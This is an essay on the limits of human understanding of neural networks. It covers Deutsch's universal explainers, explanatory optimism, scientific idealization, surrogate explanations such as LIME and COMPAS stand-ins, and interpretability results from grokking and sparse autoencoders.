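In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people can explain anything that has an explanation, so no system is permanently beyond human understanding. The biologist Richard Dawkins disagrees. He points out that our senses miss most of what happens in the universe, and he sees no reason to expect our brains to understand it. According to *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, a reader's notes on the book, Dawkins agrees with the biologist John Haldane that the universe may be "queerer than we can suppose". The astronomer Martin Rees has also suggested that parts of reality may be beyond us, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee.

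*David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion of the book, quotes Deutsch's argument about what human brains might lack. If they lack only speed and memory, computers can supply both, as pencil and paper have for centuries. Deutsch cites Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. If brains lack something that no tool could supply, then people could never explain some part of the world, and Deutsch thinks believing this is no better than believing in the supernatural.

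### From universal computers to universal explainers

Deutsch's claim about speed and memory relies on a discovery about computers. In 1936 Alan Turing described a universal machine, which can do the work of any other computing machine. It reads a description of the other machine and carries out that machine's steps one at a time. Similarly, a cheap laptop with enough extra storage can run a supercomputer's program, though an hour of the supercomputer's work might take the laptop years. A person with enough paper can also follow the steps, so Deutsch calls brains universal too.

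Deutsch believes that people are universal explainers. He guesses that any machine that can really think will be one too, and that there is no higher level for it to reach, though it might think faster or have more working memory. A reader's comment on *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (Häggström, 2022) quotes him as saying that artificial scientists will never use concepts "that humans are inherently incapable of understanding". GPT-2 XL may not be an explainer in his sense, but his argument would still cover it because it is part of the world that people can explain.

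Deutsch does not promise complete understanding. In an interview for Conversations with Tyler (2021), the economist Tyler Cowen said that he would never understand how the prime numbers are distributed, even if mathematicians settled every conjecture about them. Deutsch replied that nobody fully understands anything. By "comprehensible" he means only that understanding never has to stop at some fixed point. Hayek could have accepted that about most things, since the absolute limit he proposed was on understanding things in full detail.

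Deutsch also thinks that the limits of other animals show nothing about ours, because other animals show almost no sign of explaining anything. He describes Richard Byrne's observations of wild gorillas, which take months to learn the movements for opening a difficult nut. Some gorillas have an injury that disables the thumb and makes one of the movements useless, but they still make it every time, apparently because they never knew what it was for. This is good evidence that gorillas can copy an action without having an explanation for it, but it leaves open whether the ability to explain comes in degrees.

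### What writing and shared work add

Ordinary schoolwork gives Deutsch some support. Few people can multiply 4,738 by 6,291 in their heads, but a ten-year-old can do it on paper, because the paper holds the partial results. Good notation also reduces how much a person has to keep in mind. In the ninth century, the mathematician al-Khwarizmi wrote equations in words, such as "a square and ten roots equal thirty-nine". He did not use negative numbers, so he needed three rules for equations with a square, a root and a number. A pupil today writes x² + 10x = 39, and one formula covers all three cases.

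People working together can understand more than one person can alone, as Dennett argued against McGinn. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. The proof is more than ten thousand pages long. Few people, if any, have read it all, but many mathematicians know how its main parts fit together and can use the result to answer new questions.

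Such tools can help any one person only so much. A commenter on *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* points out that Einstein's pencil helped him because the important points went back into his head, where he could reason further with them. If the important points of a large network would fill a library, more paper would not help. *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) raises the further possibility that human mathematics may be limited because people formulate it in human language. People have often invented notation for ideas that older notation could not express, but that does not show whether some ideas are beyond any human notation.

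### Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply Deutsch's view to neural networks. They compare the set of concepts a machine can understand with the set its human interpreter can understand. If the human set contains the whole machine set, the interpreter can immediately understand every concept the machine uses. If it doesn't, people may still learn some of the missing concepts through effort, translation or good explanations. A student looking at her first chest X-ray lacks many of a radiologist's concepts, but she will learn them in training. Researchers have begun trying to teach people concepts taken from machines in a similar way.

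Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider what people could understand about an intelligence given sufficient time, concise explanations, memory devices and other tools. Any important concepts that people could not understand even with this help would be alien concepts. Under the *Strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism*, people can understand everything important for the intelligence's behaviour, so none of its important concepts are alien. Under the *Weak Principle*, people can understand most of its important behaviour. Both principles apply only to intelligences within "some explanatory complexity class".

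They call the principle a "necessary precondition" for the success of mechanistic interpretability, and say that they give no arguments for its truth. A research programme's dependence on a principle is not evidence that the principle is true.

Researchers may not need even the weak principle to be true. If they could understand only a tenth of a network's important behaviour, the principle would be false for that network, but that tenth might include the mechanism that makes it give dangerous medical advice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a larger aim. They want people to learn whatever machines discover about the world, instead of having to live by knowledge that no human understands. That aim does require something like the principle.

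### Following the steps without seeing why

Turing's result shows that a person can carry out the steps of any computation, but she can do so without understanding what they achieve. GPT-2 XL does roughly one multiplication per weight for each word it reads, so doing the multiplications for a single word by hand would take her decades, as would reading the weights. She would then know the network's prediction but not the reason for it.

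Rees gives a neater example in Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014). Anyone who has learned the geometry can picture a circle from its equation, but nobody could picture the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate pattern, from the short rule for drawing it. A computer can draw it easily.

Deutsch can accept both examples. He told Cowen that understanding is always explanatory, so he would not count decades of arithmetic as understanding. He can say that universal computation answers only the objection about speed and memory, and that universal explanation is a further claim. But then Turing's result does not support that further claim. Turing established his result by fully specifying a universal machine, and nobody has specified a universal explainer.

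Deutsch's remaining argument is that a barrier to understanding would be like the rule of Zeus, since anything might lie behind it. This is unconvincing because, as McGinn pointed out, something can be natural even if one kind of mind can't understand it, as dogs can't understand electrons. Deutsch would answer that dogs explain nothing, whereas people have already reached the only level of explanation there is. But he admits that other levels are conceivable, and only tentatively assumes there are none.

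When Deutsch used the argument to reject the idea that we live in a simulation, Cowen similarly objected that Deutsch was dismissing an empirical claim on methodological grounds. Scientists may well do better work if they assume that every problem has a solution they can find, but the assumption could still be false.

### How long "enough time" might be

A machine is universal in Turing's sense only if it has unlimited memory, and commenters in the online discussion object that human memory is finite. Others reply that people can make more storage whenever they need it, though it is harder to make more time.

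In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains why the difference between possible and feasible matters to philosophy. Whether a calculation takes 10 seconds or 20 may concern only engineers, but the choice may instead be between 10 seconds and a number of seconds with ten billion digits. Aaronson compares reading a 400-page book with reading every possible book of that length, which is also a finite task but one that nobody could complete.

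Tools help less when the work of understanding a system grows faster with the system's size. If the time needed grows with the square of the number of parts, a tool that makes a person a thousand times faster lets her handle about 32 times as many parts. If the time doubles with each extra part, as in a search through every possible circuit, the same tool lets her handle only about ten more parts.

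Aaronson also shows that people already consider feasibility when they call something known. In 2011, the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1, which has nearly 13 million digits. The phrase "the first prime larger than that" picks out exactly one number, and a simple program would eventually find it, yet hardly anyone would call that number known. Aaronson's explanation is that we have a fast method for writing out the digits of the first number, but none that we can prove is fast for the second. By the same standard, it could be wrong to call GPT-2 XL a system that people can understand, even if they would understand it given enough time.

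The optimist's best reply to the objection from time is that finding an explanation can take far longer than following it. In a 1956 letter that Aaronson discusses, Kurt Gödel considered the search for a proof of a given length. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate proofs of 1,000 binary symbols, and the universe would run down before anyone could try them all, though a person could check one in an afternoon. If machines can find good explanations of networks, people need only enough time to follow them. The objection succeeds only if the explanations are too long for people to follow, or if even machines cannot find them.

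Olle Häggström, the mathematician who wrote the blog post, makes a blunter objection in the comments. Deutsch claims that people and artificial intelligences will always be equal "in every important sense". Häggström says that similar reasoning would show that he cannot lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen, since both are universal explainers. This is a good objection to the claim of equality, because speed and skill decide many things that matter. It is weaker against the claim about concepts, since Häggström could still ask Carlsen to explain the winning plan after the game, and might well understand the answer.

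### What would refute the weak principle

Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the definition of an explanatory complexity class to future work. Computer scientists can define the class P because they have specified what counts as a machine and as a step, but there is no agreed unit of explanation. Until there is one, a defender of the principle can say that any network people fail to understand belongs to a higher class. The optimist can fairly answer that mathematicians used the idea of a mechanical procedure long before Turing made it exact. But they needed an exact definition to prove that a problem had no such procedure, and the weak principle still depends on a term that lacks one.

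To refute this claim, someone would have to specify which behaviour is important, how to measure "most" of it, and how much time and which tools people may use. They would also have to show that, for a network in the class, every possible account of most of that behaviour either contains alien concepts or is too long to learn. Failed attempts to explain the network would not be enough, because a better account might still exist.

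Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit on a more demanding kind of explanation. They show that a model cannot perform well in a sufficiently complex environment and also have an explanation that is both completely faithful and short enough for people to interpret. Leaving out small terms, their inequality is

L + S ≥ C.

L is the length of the explanation in bits. S measures how improbable the right answers are under the model, on average and also in bits, so a good model has a low S. C is the average length of the shortest program that produces the right answer, given the question. Someone with a completely faithful explanation can compute the model's probabilities, and then needs about S more bits to identify the right answer. If L and S together were less than C, the explanation and those extra bits would form a program shorter than the shortest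 one, which is impossible. For example, if C is 1,000 and S is 700, the explanation must be at least about 300 bits long.

That explanation is very short, and the inequality never requires a long one for short answers. A program need not be much longer than the text it prints, so the bound for a 500-character answer, at eight bits per character, cannot exceed about 4,000 bits. The bound can become large only for long answers or for many questions combined. The weak principle also does not require complete faithfulness. Suzuki and Wang themselves recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for a particular use.

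The conclusion of *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) would refute even the weak principle if "unexplainable" meant beyond any human understanding. The paper compares language models with expert systems, programs that follow explicit rules. But even if people couldn't replace a model with written rules, that would not show that nobody can understand how it works. A physiologist can explain how a heart pumps blood without being able to write instructions for building one. The paper also accepts that partial, local explanations have scientific and safety value.

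It also describes an earlier "Complexity Gap Theorem", according to which any explanation much simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. This is compatible with the weak principle. The usual rule for a pendulum fails for wide swings, but it still explains how most pendulum clocks keep time.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) may be a step towards defining "human-understandable". It treats interpretability as communication between a model and a user with limited resources, and requires that the concepts they share determine the model's output. If a model classifies something as an apple because it is small and round, changing the picture's background should not change the answer. If the answer does change, something outside the shared concepts is affecting it. Such a test could show how much of a network's behaviour depends on concepts that its users do not yet have. To show that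 those concepts were alien, someone would also have to show that people could never learn them.

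## Whether understanding requires a simpler model

A mole of gas contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules. Recording each one's position and velocity takes six numbers, so a complete description of the gas at one instant would contain more than a million billion times as many numbers as GPT-2 XL has weights. Yet a school pupil can learn why the gas presses on its container as hard as it does. The law is PV = nRT, where P is the pressure, V the volume, n the number of moles, T the temperature above absolute zero and R a constant.

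The usual derivation treats the molecules as points that never touch or attract one another. Suppose a molecule of mass m bounces at speed v between two walls a distance L apart. It hits the right-hand wall every 2L/v seconds, and its momentum changes by 2mv each time, so its average push on that wall is 2mv ÷ (2L/v), or mv²/L. Dividing by the area of the wall gives a pressure of mv²/V. Adding up all the molecules gives PV = nRT, because the average of mv² is proportional to the temperature. Someone who has followed this can see that if a piston halves the length of the box and the temperature stays the same, the pressure will double, since each molecule will hit the end wall twice as often.

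A simple model of a gas assumes that molecules cross their container without hitting one another. In ordinary air, a molecule travels less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre between collisions, so hardly any cross a container this way. Philosophers call such a deliberately false assumption an idealization. If a simple, partly false model can explain a gas, people may not need to hold all of a system in mind to understand it. Philosophers disagree about whether the falsehood itself helps or is merely harmless, and their answers affect how far anyone should trust a simplified account of a neural network.

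### What a false model can teach

The philosopher Michael Strevens thinks idealizations show people which factors make no difference. His test, as Sullivan (2024) describes it in *SIDEs*, is to remove factors from an explanation for as long as what remains still entails the event. In a gas, collisions between molecules make no difference to the pressure because they only pass momentum from one molecule to another. The attraction between molecules makes very little difference if the gas is thin and hot. A physicist who sets this attraction to zero, a value everyone in the field knows is false, is telling colleagues that they can ignore it.

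A more accurate equation, due to the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals, corrects for the attraction (a) and for the space that the molecules take up (b):

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT.

For a mole of carbon dioxide at 50 °C in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law and van der Waals's equation give pressures that differ by less than half a per cent. In a half-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure about a fifth higher than van der Waals's equation does, and the van der Waals figure is much closer to the true pressure.

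Kareem Khalifa, who holds that understanding must rest on truths, can accept all this and still deny that the falsehood contributes to understanding. Sullivan, drawing on a paper she wrote with him, points out that physicists can also start from an accurate theory and add one correction after another to the gas law. In a thin, hot gas, the corrections soon become too small to matter. So physicists could discover that the interactions are irrelevant without pretending that molecules don't interact. On this view, the pupil understands the gas because she has learned the truth that interactions hardly affect the pressure of a thin gas. This seems right about gases. Sullivan still thinks the simple law is worth keeping permanently because, unlike the longer equation, it separates what matters from what doesn't.

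Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik think falsehoods can do more than this. Elgin regards useful falsehoods as part of a scientist's understanding, and she would not expect that understanding to survive if they were all removed. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, retells Potochnik's example of vampire bats, which must feed every night. A bat that has fed will bring up blood for one that has not, though natural selection would seem to favour bats that don't share. Biologists explain the sharing as a repeated game. Suppose a hungry bat gains 5 points from a meal and a full bat loses 1 point by giving it. If two bats always help each other and each goes hungry ten times, each ends up 40 points ahead. A bat that never gives gets only one meal from a partner that repays like with like, and ends up with 5 points.

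In the model, the bats meet only in pairs, reproduce asexually and belong to an infinite population. Some of these false assumptions leave out factors that affect the outcome, since bad luck can wipe out a useful trait in a small colony. Potochnik thinks scientists leave such factors out precisely because they matter and would hide the pattern from people who cannot follow every cause at once. Khalifa could again look for a truth behind the model, perhaps that bats benefit from sharing in the long run if other things are equal. But the "other things" here include real causes, and nobody could list them all.

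Carl Craver and David Kaplan, who defend the view that scientists explain things by describing mechanisms, say that more detail improves an explanation only if it is relevant to the particular thing someone wants to explain. Critics often take defenders of this view to want as much detail as possible. For example, the attraction between molecules is a distraction when explaining the pressure in a weather balloon, but it is needed to explain why carbon dioxide turns liquid when squeezed, because an ideal gas, which lacks this attraction, would never liquefy.

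Henk de Regt is concerned with whether people can use a theory. Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, adopts his criterion, on which a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing an exact calculation. The pupil with the piston passes this test, but nobody could pass it with a list of 10²⁴ numbers. Intelligibility depends on the user's skills and background knowledge, so a theory may be intelligible only to specialists. According to the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, understanding in his sense does not depend on truth. An obvious objection is that Ptolemy's earth-centred theory would then pass the test, since a trained medieval astronomer could use it to say roughly what Mars would do next. De Regt can answer that a theory must also fit the evidence,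 and that Ptolemy's stopped doing so.

Daniel Wilkenfeld connects understanding with compression. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain his view, a person understands some observations if she has a more concise account from which she could reproduce them or predict new ones. This would explain why people with limited memories need simpler models. But the gas law compresses only measurements of pressure, volume and temperature. It cannot reproduce the positions of the molecules, so whether a compression succeeds depends on what someone wants to know. It also depends on how length is measured. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish the number of things an explanation posits, its length given what the listener already knows, and its description length. These measures can rank explanations differently. The number of things posited is especially ambiguous, because one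 could say that the gas model posits one kind of thing or 6 × 10²³ things. For a human listener, the length given what she already knows seems the most relevant.

People need a simpler account of a system as large as a mole of gas. The account need not contain falsehoods, but a partly false one is often the easiest to use, and only someone who knows where it fails can use it safely. Physicists know where the ideal gas law fails because they can compare it with better equations and nearly two centuries of measurements.

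### When the more accurate model is harder to understand

Chirimuuta argues that scientists sometimes have to choose between predicting a system accurately and understanding it. In one of her examples, researchers try to let paralysed people move a cursor or a robotic arm by thought. A computer has to work out the intended movement from the firing of cells in the brain's motor cortex. For nearly three decades, researchers could do this with a simple model from 1986. Each cell has a preferred direction and fires faster the closer the intended movement is to that direction. The computer in effect draws an arrow for each cell in its preferred direction, makes the arrow longer the faster the cell fires, and adds up the arrows. It is easy to see that the cursor will go left if the cells that prefer "left" speed up.

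This model assumes that firing rates follow a cosine curve and that the preferred directions are evenly spread, but researchers now believe that neither is true. It still worked surprisingly well, partly because users' brains corrected for the bias while the cursor was moving. A better statistical method followed in 2006, and later a neural network trained on recordings of brain activity did better still. But training the network didn't require a hypothesis about what the cells represent, and its builders have little idea how it turns firing rates into movements.

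Research on vision took a similar course. In the early models, a cell simply added up the light falling on different parts of its patch of the scene. These models predicted responses to dots and bars fairly well but failed with photographs. More recently, a network trained on retinal cells' responses to 25 minutes of film predicted their responses to new images. Chirimuuta thinks scientists can use such networks to predict responses but not to explain why the brain uses this code rather than another.

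Chirimuuta does not claim that the trade-off holds throughout science, and she allows that mathematicians may one day find a way to extract the code from the network. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls the belief in a general trade-off a myth. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she found that the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Interpretable results led to larger gains because they let the team find and correct mistakes in the data. Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables whose columns already mean something, such as a person's age or the history of a cable. Language models work from raw text, so Chirimuuta's cases are probably a better guide to them.

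### Rudin's objection and Fleisher's reply

People often explain a complex model with a simpler model that imitates its answers. Rudin, who is concerned with decisions about matters such as bail and medical treatment, writes that "Explanations must be wrong." If the simpler model matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original, so the two must differ somewhere. A simpler model that agrees with the original in 90% of cases misdescribes it in the other 10%, and someone who cannot tell which cases those are has no good reason to trust the explanation in any particular case.

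A simpler model that agrees with the original 90% of the time can be more or less useful than that figure suggests, depending mainly on whether anyone knows where the errors are. If a bank's model turns down nine applicants out of ten, the rule "refuse everyone" agrees with it 90% of the time and explains nothing. But if a user knows that all the disagreements concern applicants over seventy, they could rely on the simpler model's predictions for everybody else, as an engineer relies on the ideal gas law at low pressure.

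Rudin also objects that even a stand-in that always agreed with the original might use different information to get the same results. Courts in the United States use a program called COMPAS to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that the formula depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal record in the data, so a formula based partly on race could match the scores of a program that used only age and record quite well. Rudin thinks ProPublica's formula may have got the scores roughly right for the wrong reasons. She would rather avoid stand-ins by using models that people can read. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, but a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicts arrests equally well.

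Fleisher accepts that stand-ins work differently from the original and sometimes disagree with it. He doesn't think this means they give people little understanding, because the gas law and the bat model have the same two faults. His main example is LIME. Suppose a bank's network refuses a loan to a woman who earns £30,000 and owes £12,000. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of her application, runs the network on them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. If the sum has a large negative weight for debt and none for age, the explanation is that her debt led to the refusal.

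In Fleisher's view, this sum plays the same role for the network as idealizations do in science. It is simple enough to follow, and its zeros show people what to ignore. It also focuses on small changes, the ones an applicant can most likely make. But something with a weight of zero could still matter a great deal if it changed by a large amount.

Fleisher concedes that a false model can be simple and still be no good. LIME and a rival method called SHAP can pick out different features as the most important for the same decision, and Fleisher admits that successful uses of such methods may be rare so far. He insists only that nothing rules out success in principle. He also considers how anyone could check a simplified model against a network that nobody understands. He answers that biologists have the same problem with bats, and judge their models partly by how well they predict. People who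 study networks are better placed than biologists, because they can run the network itself on as many new cases as they like.

Sullivan applies Strevens's standard to LIME and SHAP and concludes that they are at risk of failing it. One version of the test requires the simpler model to give the same answer as the network for every input. In one comparison, the best method came close to 85% agreement, and LIME often did worse. Another version requires the network's decision to stay the same after removing the features that the simpler model treats as irrelevant. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had done exactly this, but other researchers had built models whose most important feature did not appear in LIME's and SHAP's explanations.

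Her example of a bad idealization is a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computing time, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 km, but they let nitrogen from farms spread much farther. This overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the assumption did not last. The assumption would have been harmless if the only question had been how much nitrogen lands right beside a highway.

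Fleisher and Sullivan can both be right, since he defends what stand-ins could do and she criticises what the popular ones have done. LIME might also do better by Potochnik's standard, which allows scientists to leave out things that matter, but the people who receive the explanation then need to know what it leaves out. Sullivan notes that physicists generally know where the idealizations in the gas law are, whereas many people who receive an explanation of a model's decision know little about how such models work. For example, a loan applicant who sees a weight of zero beside her age may well conclude that her age could never matter.

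### Stand-ins that fail on new data

An idealization is safe only if what it omits makes no difference in the cases that matter, and these often include cases nobody has tried yet. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this on small Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, which they trained to complete strings of brackets. After "( [ ]", for example, the only closing bracket that fits is ")". The training set contained 200,000 strings, with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep.

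The networks' solution resembled one people had already written by hand. The first layer computes how deeply nested each position is, and the second uses that depth to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The networks reached perfect accuracy on familiar bracket patterns and almost perfect accuracy on new ones, but about 75% on strings nested more deeply than those in training.

The second layer selects positions by comparing lists of numbers, one for each position. Friedman and colleagues simplified these lists with a standard statistical method that keeps only the directions in which they vary most. With four directions left, the simplified network gave the same answer as the original nearly every time on familiar patterns. On new patterns, it often gave a different answer, although the original was still almost perfect. A researcher who had tested only familiar patterns could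 easily have believed that she had found everything that mattered. A version with eight directions did badly at depths 11 and 12, which the original handled well.

In unfamiliar cases, the original model apparently used detail that the simplified lists left out. The lists kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which may be enough for easier strings.

Friedman and colleagues also found the opposite error. The second layer normally gives most of its attention to one earlier bracket and a little to others. When they forced it to attend only to the highest-scoring bracket, the simplified network matched the original on everything except the most deeply nested strings, where it did slightly better, so someone relying on it would have overestimated the original on those strings.

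They also trained somewhat larger networks to predict the next character in Java programs. Simplified versions matched these networks less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, though deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference. The gap was widest for words that had appeared earlier in the same program. When they simplified only one component, which seems to copy such words, agreement with the original network on those words fell to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

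All these networks were tiny, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They think fitting the simplifications to a wider range of data might narrow the gap in some cases. That would help only with kinds of data that someone had thought to include. Hadad and colleagues found circuits that passed ordinary tests and then failed on almost identical pictures. Together, these results show that success on familiar inputs is weak evidence of success on new ones.

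Researchers now use stand-ins for much larger models. Typically they train a second network to reproduce the original's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that such a stand-in may contain features and circuits that the original lacks. A researcher who finds no circuit for deception in the stand-in also cannot conclude that the original has none. The survey recommends a stricter test, in which researchers replace a value inside the stand-in with the value it has for another input, make the corresponding change in the original, and check whether both outputs change in the same way.

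### Matching the answers and matching the steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two senses in which an explanation of a network can be faithful. It has *behavioural faithfulness* if it gives the same outputs as the network. It has *explanatory faithfulness* if its steps match too, meaning that for a chosen range of inputs, the values it gives at each stage are close to the network's activations at the corresponding layer.

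If a pupil has only memorised her times tables, an account of how to multiply would match her answers but would not explain how she gets them. ProPublica's formula for COMPAS had some of this behavioural faithfulness, and Rudin complains that people mistook it for explanatory faithfulness.

Researchers check a network's steps partly by interfering with them. *Query Circuits* (2025) explains that they test whether a circuit is sufficient, and also run the network without it to test whether it is necessary. Passing the necessity test proves little by itself. In the paper's experiments, some methods found better circuits than others, but the network did badly whichever circuit was removed. Similarly, removing almost any wheel stops a watch, but that does not show that the wheel was driving the others.

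Researchers who look inside the same network may disagree about how it works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two teams that studied the same task and published seemingly valid explanations that proposed incompatible mechanisms. Such disagreements don't always mean that someone is wrong. Williams and colleagues observe that biologists study the same living things as ecosystems, organisms, organs and molecules, and that no single level is the true one. They suspect that a network can also be divided up in several useful ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, however, believe that the network contains one underlying explanation for researchers to find. The comparison with biology supports Williams and colleagues when two accounts describe different levels, since an ecologist and a cell biologist can both be right, but it doesn't show that two incompatible accounts of the same step can both be right.

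Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require an explanation in mechanistic interpretability to refer to real things inside the network. By that standard, an account that depends on idealizations may be a useful rule of thumb, but not the kind of explanation they want. Fleisher, by contrast, would count it as a source of genuine understanding. The two views are closer than this suggests, because even explanatory faithfulness requires only a close match with the network over a limited range of inputs.

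### How precise an explanation has to be

Somebody therefore has to decide how close an approximation must be. Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *Dmitry’s Koan* (2025) that people can only interpret a neural network at a given scale of precision. He illustrates this with two absurd extremes.

At one extreme, a crude explanation of a large language model could be a table of which words tend to follow the previous two or three. By the usual measure of error, such a table accounts for most of the model's advantage over an untrained network. If the average error per word were 16 bits for the untrained network, 6 for the table and 3 for the large model, the table would account for 10 of the 13 bits of improvement, or about three-quarters. But it could never hold a conversation, because the remaining 3 bits include nearly everything that makes the model interesting. At the opposite extreme, an explanation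 would have to cover every accident of training, including noise that does nothing useful.

The hard decisions are about details that matter only slightly. A language model may have a circuit that reproduces one quotation from an obscure piece of fan fiction, and this circuit slightly improves its predictions. Vaintrob thinks a good account would include only the fact that the model has many such circuits, which would be an explanation of the principle in Hayek's sense.

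Vaintrob also suggests a way to make the choice of precision explicit. Engineers often save copies of a network during training, and the earlier copies make more errors. A researcher can choose a level of error, find the saved copy that performs at that level, and check whether her finding holds for it. If the circuit she discovered appears only in later copies, it belongs to a finer scale than the one she chose.

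Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that people must choose what to measure. For the mole of carbon dioxide in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law gives the pressure to within 1% but not to within 0.1%. It cannot predict, to any precision, when the gas will turn liquid.

Average agreement can be a poor measure of how well a simpler model stands in for a network, because it gives little weight to rare cases. If a network answers a million questions a day and the simpler model agrees with it on 99.9% of them, the simpler model is wrong about a thousand answers a day. These errors may be scattered at random, or they may include every question about the dose of a certain drug. Someone who wants to know how the network produces grammatical English can ignore them, but they may be the only cases that matter to someone who wants to know whether it will ever recommend a lethal dose.

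## How much of trained neural networks has been explained so far

Researchers who explain part of a neural network usually have no known correct explanation to check theirs against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording avoided this problem by applying neuroscience methods to a machine that people already understood. They simulated the 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer, while it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

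Neuroscientists often find out what a part of the brain does by seeing what an animal cannot do without it. Jonas and Kording therefore disabled the transistors one at a time. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. For some of the remaining 385, losing the transistor stopped only one game. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two digits, which one game happened to need in a way the others did not, so a neuroscientist would be wrong to call one of them a Donkey Kong transistor.

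The 6502 has an explanation that its designers knew and students can still learn, but these methods did not find it. Instead, a repeatable experiment supported a misleading label. The same can happen with a trained network, where there are no designers' drawings to check the label against.

### A small network that people can follow

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues gave a nearly complete account of one trained network, a small Transformer that had learned to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 60 + 70, the answer is 130 − 113 = 17. The network trained on about 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It memorised these first and only later learned to do the others.

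Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats numbers as angles. Imagine a dial whose pointer moves 44.6° for every 1 that someone adds. After 113 steps the pointer has gone round exactly 14 times and is back where it started, so 130 and 17 are at the same place on the dial, and the remainder takes care of itself. For 60 + 70, the method goes like this:

1. The network looks up the cosine and sine of each number's angle. Leaving out full turns, 60 is at 156.1° and 70 is at 242.1°.
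2. It combines them by a rule from school trigonometry, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Here that is (−0.914)(−0.468) − (0.405)(−0.884), or 0.786, which is the cosine of 38.2°. A similar rule gives the sine.
3. It scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and 38.2°. Since 17 is at 38.2°, the angle is zero and the score is 1, the highest possible.

One dial is not enough, because 25 is only about 3° from 17 on it and scores 0.998. The network uses five dials with different step sizes and adds up the scores. On a dial that moves 111.5° at each step, 25 is almost opposite 17 and scores −0.99. If all five dials counted equally, 17 would score 5 and 25 only about 1.4.

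The team checked this account against the network's internal activity as well as its answers. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula based on a single dial accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. The network failed when they removed the signals belonging to the five dials, but improved slightly when they removed everything else.

Anyone who has learned this method can say what the network will do with any sum and why, so people really do understand the network. But it is tiny, and mathematicians understood its task long ago. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) found that even similar networks, trained on the same kind of sum with different settings, sometimes learn a different method.

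### Extracting features, and what is left over

Researchers who looked inside language models kept finding *polysemantic* neurons, which seemed to respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping patterns across the same neurons. If that is right, researchers have to separate the patterns before they can interpret them.

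Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, did this for a language model with a single layer. They used a stand-in called a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the network's activations by adding a few features from a long list. Suppose two neurons have activations of 4 and 3. The autoencoder might have a feature for French text, which adds 1 to the first neuron and 0.5 to the second for each unit of strength, and a feature for food, which adds 0.5 to both. French at strength 3 and food at strength 2 add up to 4 and 2.5, which leaves 0.5 on the second neuron. Researchers usually compare the squares of the remainder and the original activations, here 0.25 out of 16 + 9 = 25, or 1%.

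The features were much easier to interpret than the neurons. The median neuron in that model scored 0 on a scale that went up to 14. Cammarata recalls that a 0 meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron.

In 2024 Anthropic's researchers scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and published the results in their Transformer Circuits Thread. They extracted up to 34 million features from one middle layer of the model. On average, fewer than 300 of these were active at a time, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in that layer's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The researchers had yet to analyze the other layers.

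Such percentages understate how much the unexplained remainder matters. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with the version rebuilt from features usually makes a model only as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers had made the damage look small by reporting the average error on an ordinary scale. A rise in error from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because early progress in training takes little computing power and later progress takes much more. To study a whole circuit, a researcher has to replace several layers at once, which may do even more damage.

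Even a small unexplained remainder would not show that a network had been understood. Autoencoders can score well on common measures even when applied to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, so a good score does not prove that the features they find are part of what a network learned. Hyperdimensional quotes Chris Olah, who led much of this research at Anthropic, as suggesting that a large part of what goes on in networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

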